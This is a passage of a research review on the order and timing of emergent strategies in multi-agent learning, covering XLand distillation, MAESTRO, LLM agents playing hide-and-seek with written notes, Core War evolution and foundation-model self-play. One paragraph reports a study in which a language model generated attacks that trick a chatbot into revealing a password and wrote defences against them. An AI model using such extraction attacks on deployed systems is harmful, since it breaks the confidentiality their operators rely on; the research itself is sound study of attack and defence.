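Distillation can improve an agent's performance as well as save training time. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the researchers trained a student network to imitate a teacher of the same design, saved after 25 billion steps. Even with the teacher's experience counted as part of its own, the student went on to score much higher than a teacher that kept training. The researchers suggest that distillation helps an agent overcome harmful representations from early in training.

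The student copies the teacher's actions but not its network parameters, so some chance features of the teacher's network may disappear while chance features of its behaviour survive.

Suppose two routes around a pillar are equally fast, and the best agent in the first generation happens to go left. The researchers choose it for its overall score, which the habit doesn't affect, but its students learn to go left too. If each new generation has a 90% chance of keeping the habit, all four later generations will have it about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If all five generations had started afresh, with left and right equally likely, they would all go the same way only about 6% of the time. Someone who treated the generations as separate runs would mistake the inherited habit for evidence that the game favours going left.

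The habit can also spread indirectly. The former best agent remains in the pool of co-players, so later agents may learn a counter-strategy that works only against players who go left. Copying an agent within a population passes on even more, because the copy includes the whole network and the current training tasks.

Later training can remove an inherited habit that reduces reward, such as a seeker standing still while the hider walks out of view, though a harmless habit is more likely to persist. In the fifth generation, distillation covered only the first 4 billion of about 120 billion training steps, or about 3%. It also applied only when the agent had not just received a reward, which left the agent more freedom in how to behave after reaching the goal.

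Stooke and colleagues report a single chain of five generations, with no independent repetition. Each generation learned from the last, so the whole chain counts as one run, like the population in Capture the Flag. It provides very little evidence of how often the order would repeat, and none of how much onset times vary. The shaded bands in the paper's graphs show the gap between the best and worst agents in a population, not between separate chains.

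Researchers could measure the effect of inheritance by training several fifth-generation agents from the same teacher and several more from teachers in separate chains. If students of one teacher resembled each other more than they resembled the other students, chance features of that teacher's training would have carried over to them.

### Choosing tasks and opponents together

An arena that is difficult against one opponent may be easy against another. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, therefore select the two as a pair. They illustrate the problem with an agent's regret in four arenas against three opponents:

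| | Arena 1 | Arena 2 | Arena 3 | Arena 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Arena 3 has the highest average regret of the arenas, and opponent C has the highest of the opponents. Choosing the arena and opponent separately therefore pairs arena 3 with opponent C, where the agent's regret is 0.4. But the agent has most to learn from playing opponent A in arena 1, where its regret is 0.6.

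MAESTRO keeps past versions of the agent as opponents. For each opponent, it stores a separate list of the arenas where the current agent has high regret against it. These opponents no longer change, so they don't cause the regret estimates to go out of date.

The researchers tested MAESTRO on a racing game and on LaserTag, in which two players on a grid with walls try to tag each other. They compared it with six alternatives, each pairing one of two ways of choosing arenas with one of three ways of choosing opponents. As training progressed, MAESTRO selected LaserTag arenas with more and more walls. The arenas also grew at first, but began to shrink once stronger opponents had joined the pool. In a small arena, the players meet sooner and more often.

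Methods that chose arenas by regret but chose opponents separately also came to favour dense walls, though they shrank the arenas less. This suggests that task selection alone can explain the walls, while the shrinking depends on how tasks and opponents interact. Freezing the pool of opponents midway through training would test this more directly. If the arenas then stopped shrinking, stronger opponents would be the likely cause of the earlier shrinking.

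Joint selection also affected timing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did better at first because they updated their policies more often, while MAESTRO uses some games to evaluate new arenas instead of training the agent. MAESTRO soon overtook the other methods, so an early comparison would have ranked them differently.

MAESTRO trains a single policy throughout, without population-based training or a teacher, so the policy inherits nothing from earlier generations. Samvelyan and colleagues trained ten seeds on LaserTag and five on the racing game to compare how well the methods played. The same runs could provide evidence about the order in which strategies emerge if researchers recorded when agents began to chase, hide behind walls and avoid long corridors.

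## When the agents start from pretrained models

XLand's first generation of agents started with random networks, and later generations learned habits from a teacher. Some recent experiments instead use agents built on pretrained models, which have already learned from huge amounts of text and images that walls block the view and that people climb ramps. This prior knowledge affects how long strategies take to appear and may affect their order.

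### What prior knowledge changes

Prior knowledge can greatly shorten discovery, the first step in the two-step model of timing. An untrained agent may need about 100,000 attempts to complete a five-step trick by chance. If a pretrained seeker tries to climb a ramp in one game out of five and succeeds in a tenth of those games, its first success takes 50 games on average.

Prior knowledge can also change which strategies are difficult. If a strategy is familiar, a pretrained agent may only have to learn how to carry it out. Box surfing is unfamiliar, and everyday experience suggests it can't work, so a pretrained seeker might take even longer to discover it, relative to ramp use, than the 2019 agents did.

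Pretraining could change the timing of counter-strategies the most. Hiders that learn from scratch start locking ramps only after seekers have begun to climb them, because locking ramps gains them nothing until then. A pretrained hider can work out what a ramp would let the seeker do and lock it in the first game. Ramp defence would then come before ramp use, and the seekers might never get to use a ramp.

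### Hide-and-seek with written notes

*AgentGarten* (October 2026) uses a variant of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. The hider prepares the arena, and then the seeker takes its turn. The agents run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

Each agent sees the arena in first-person images and, unlike the 2019 agents, never receives coordinates. The simulator tracks the objects and exports the shapes in view, which a neural network turns into realistic pictures. The agents act by writing short Python programs for moving around and handling objects, then look at the result. One program can cover several steps, such as walking to a ramp, grabbing it and dragging it to a wall, so the agent doesn't have to find the sequence by chance, one movement at a time.

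The agents learn by taking notes, while the model's parameters stay the same. Each role has its own playbook of short files, each containing one lesson and some including code. The playbooks start empty. After each round of five games, each role reviews its programs and what it saw, looks for mistakes and adds new files. The next round's agents start fresh conversations and read the playbook, which is their only link to earlier games.

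In the recorded run, hiders built a shelter out of panels by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). In one game, a hider moved a panel to block an entrance. In another, a seeker's leap from a ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Shelters also came before ramps in 2019, but the match is weak evidence of a consistent order. There is only one run, and two strategies in random order would match the 2019 result half the time. The game's incentives also favour this order. The researchers describe no ramp defence, the strategy whose place in the order prior knowledge seems most likely to change.

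The paper's abstract contrasts four rounds with millions, but the paper warns against treating the comparison as an efficiency ratio, which would ignore all of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining.

Ten rounds is still a long time for an agent that knows what ramps are for. The researchers think the main difficulty was turning abstract knowledge into movements that worked, using only images to judge distances. The seekers' programs and notes could show whether this is right. If they mention climbing in round 1, the seekers spent most of that time learning how to do it, but if they first mention it in round 9, the seekers were slow to think of it.

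Written notes also speed up the second step of the timing model. A policy-gradient method may need many updates to turn a rare success into a habit, but a single note can change how an agent plays in the next round. Mistakes can spread just as quickly. If an early seeker wrote that ramps were too short to get over walls, later seekers might stop trying to use them, making the run strongly path dependent. Researchers could test for this by giving the same playbook to several new series of agents, or by deleting one note and continuing the run.

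The same method produced uneven progress in four other simulated worlds, where the agents played one episode in each of four rounds. An agent driving a wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. Two agents herding sheep scored 60, 90.1, 87.6 and 88.3. Given this much variation between rounds, agents in a second hide-and-seek run might start using ramps several rounds earlier or later.

The agents' instructions could also affect timing. *AgentGarten*'s appendix prints them for the four other worlds but not for hide-and-seek. In one, two cars have to swap ends of a one-lane bridge, and the instructions mention marked areas on the banks where cars can pass each other. If the hide-and-seek instructions included a similar remark about ramps, it could have led seekers to climb sooner.

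### Competing programs in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* evolved Core War programs in 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written program. In every round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly altered programs, and the algorithm kept those that did best against the winners of earlier rounds.

To compare the runs, the researchers measured each program's behaviour by how well it did against each of 317 human-written programs, and represented its code as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. The runs converged in behaviour, but their code remained as varied as before.

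The convergence was weak. It didn't occur in every run and showed up only in statistics across many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The embeddings used to measure convergence in code contain information about how the programs work, not only superficial features such as variable names. A simple formula based on the embeddings predicted 44% of the variation in the share of human-written programs that a program could beat or draw with. This makes it less likely that the lack of convergence in code came from a flaw in the measure.

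The model's memory of existing programs can't alone explain why the evolved programs converged in behaviour. Programs the model wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average, and the researchers note that the game's programming language, Redcode, is relatively rare in training data. However, all 96 runs used the same model and the same instructions, which included several example programs, and this could have made the results more alike. Repeating the experiment with a different model would show whether programs still converged on the same behaviour.

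The choice of opponents affected whether old strategies could return. When programs evolved against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest, the number of three-way cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, fell by 77%. The programs also exploited the simulator, for example by producing extremely large numbers, and the researchers had to add code to handle this.

These results show how similar the runs became, but not whether strategies such as self-copying or bombing the opponent's memory appeared in the same order.

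### Measuring what the model already knows

Removing feedback is one way to measure the effect of prior knowledge. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compares an open-loop control with three methods that improve strategies through competition. In the control, the model receives an earlier strategy and writes a new one without any information about how well either performed, so any success must come from the model's prior knowledge.

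The first test of the methods was Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower evader that can turn freely. GPT-4o wrote 250 strategies for each side as computer programs. Even without feedback, it produced pursuers that were better than two designed by humans, though it had trouble producing good evaders. The researchers suggest that the model had learned many methods of pursuit from textbooks and public code.

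In the second game, attackers try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. With feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found attacks that beat the first six of seven levels of defence. Without feedback, the typical success rate was 15% on levels 3 and 4 and zero on levels 5 to 7. The game is adapted from a public one, so these low rates show that a model can't necessarily play a game well just because it is on the internet, though newer models may know more of the answers.

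Defending was easier than attacking. Within ten attempts, the model wrote defences that stopped all 18 attacks in a test set, even without feedback. Similarly, hiders in hide-and-seek learned to secure the ramps much faster than seekers had learned to use them. But the 18 attacks were fixed, so the test doesn't show how long a continuing arms race would take.

Dharna and colleagues also tried to evolve Car Tag strategies without a language model. When they edited the text of the programs at random, none of the resulting programs ran. With edits designed by hand, about half ran, but after 250 generations they all fell into the same one of the 625 categories that the researchers used to measure variety. Prior knowledge matters a lot here because most random changes to a program break it.

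The researchers ran each method with three seeds in Car Tag. They compared the variety and quality of the strategies, which doesn't show whether the strategies appeared in a consistent order.

### A pretrained model as the teacher

Prior knowledge can also affect the order of learning when the players start untrained. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) trained players on a series of tasks, each a small StarCraft II battle against the game's built-in AI, which doesn't learn. After every 10 million training steps, a model that can process video analyzed a recorded battle and chose the next task.

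In one case, the agents had a win rate of zero, but the video showed them clearly outnumbering their enemies before losing to the last one. The model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose to about 80%. A method based only on the win rate could have moved them to another task even though they were close to winning.

The published example of a task sequence begins with marines fighting marines, moves on to other types of troops and then to mixed teams, and mostly gets harder. This order came partly from the researchers, who instructed the model to raise the difficulty or change the map when the agents won more than 70% of battles, and to lower the difficulty or change the map when they won less than 30%. Pantè and colleagues used five seeds to measure the agents' final performance but give only one example sequence for each method, so it is unclear how much the order of tasks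 varied.

### The game or prior knowledge

If further runs with pretrained agents also produced shelters before ramps, the order could come from the game itself or from the agents' pretraining data. That data includes general facts about walls and ramps, and probably the 2019 result itself, since OpenAI described the series of six strategies in a public announcement. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains the answers to a test.

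The 2019 agents were not pretrained on text, so the game can produce this order without prior knowledge. The game is therefore the more likely explanation for the order, though prior knowledge probably accounts for most of the difference in timing. But the game and prior knowledge would both lead agents to build shelters first, so seeing that order again in the same game would do little to show which is responsible.

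Box surfing would be more revealing than building shelters or climbing ramps, because an agent wouldn't think of it through common sense alone. If a pretrained seeker planned to surf in its first few games, before it had surfed by accident, it would most likely have learned the strategy from the published result.

A broader test would change the objects and the physics so that the two explanations predict different things.

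| Change to the game | If the game sets the order | If prior knowledge sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects replace panels and ramps but do the same jobs | Shelters still come before climbing | The order varies between runs |
| Ramps slide away, but a flat disc lifts anyone who stands on it | Seekers soon switch to the disc | Seekers keep trying the ramps |
| The hider starts on a high ledge, out of sight from the floor | Climbing comes before shelters | Shelters still come first |

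The ledge is the strongest of these tests because it reverses the incentives. The seeker needs to climb from the start, and the hider gains nothing from a shelter until the seeker can reach the ledge. The test with unfamiliar objects would also show how much prior knowledge affects timing. If the order stayed the same but each strategy took five times as many rounds to appear, that would mean knowing what the objects were for had made the strategies appear sooner without determining their order.

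*AgentGarten*'s simulator would suit such a test because its rules are ordinary code that researchers can rewrite. Changing the colours and materials in the images wouldn't be enough, since a ramp would still have the shape of a ramp. Researchers should also train some agents from scratch in each altered game, to find out the order in which strategies emerge without prior knowledge.

Repeating the test enough times to show that at least 90% of runs follow an order would take only 1,450 games, because it requires 29 matching runs of 50 games each. But if every run used GPT-6 Astra, the agents would share the same pretraining, much as students of one XLand teacher share its habits, and the result would apply only to that model. Using models from different companies would help, although many of them were probably trained on the same accounts of the 2019 experiment.
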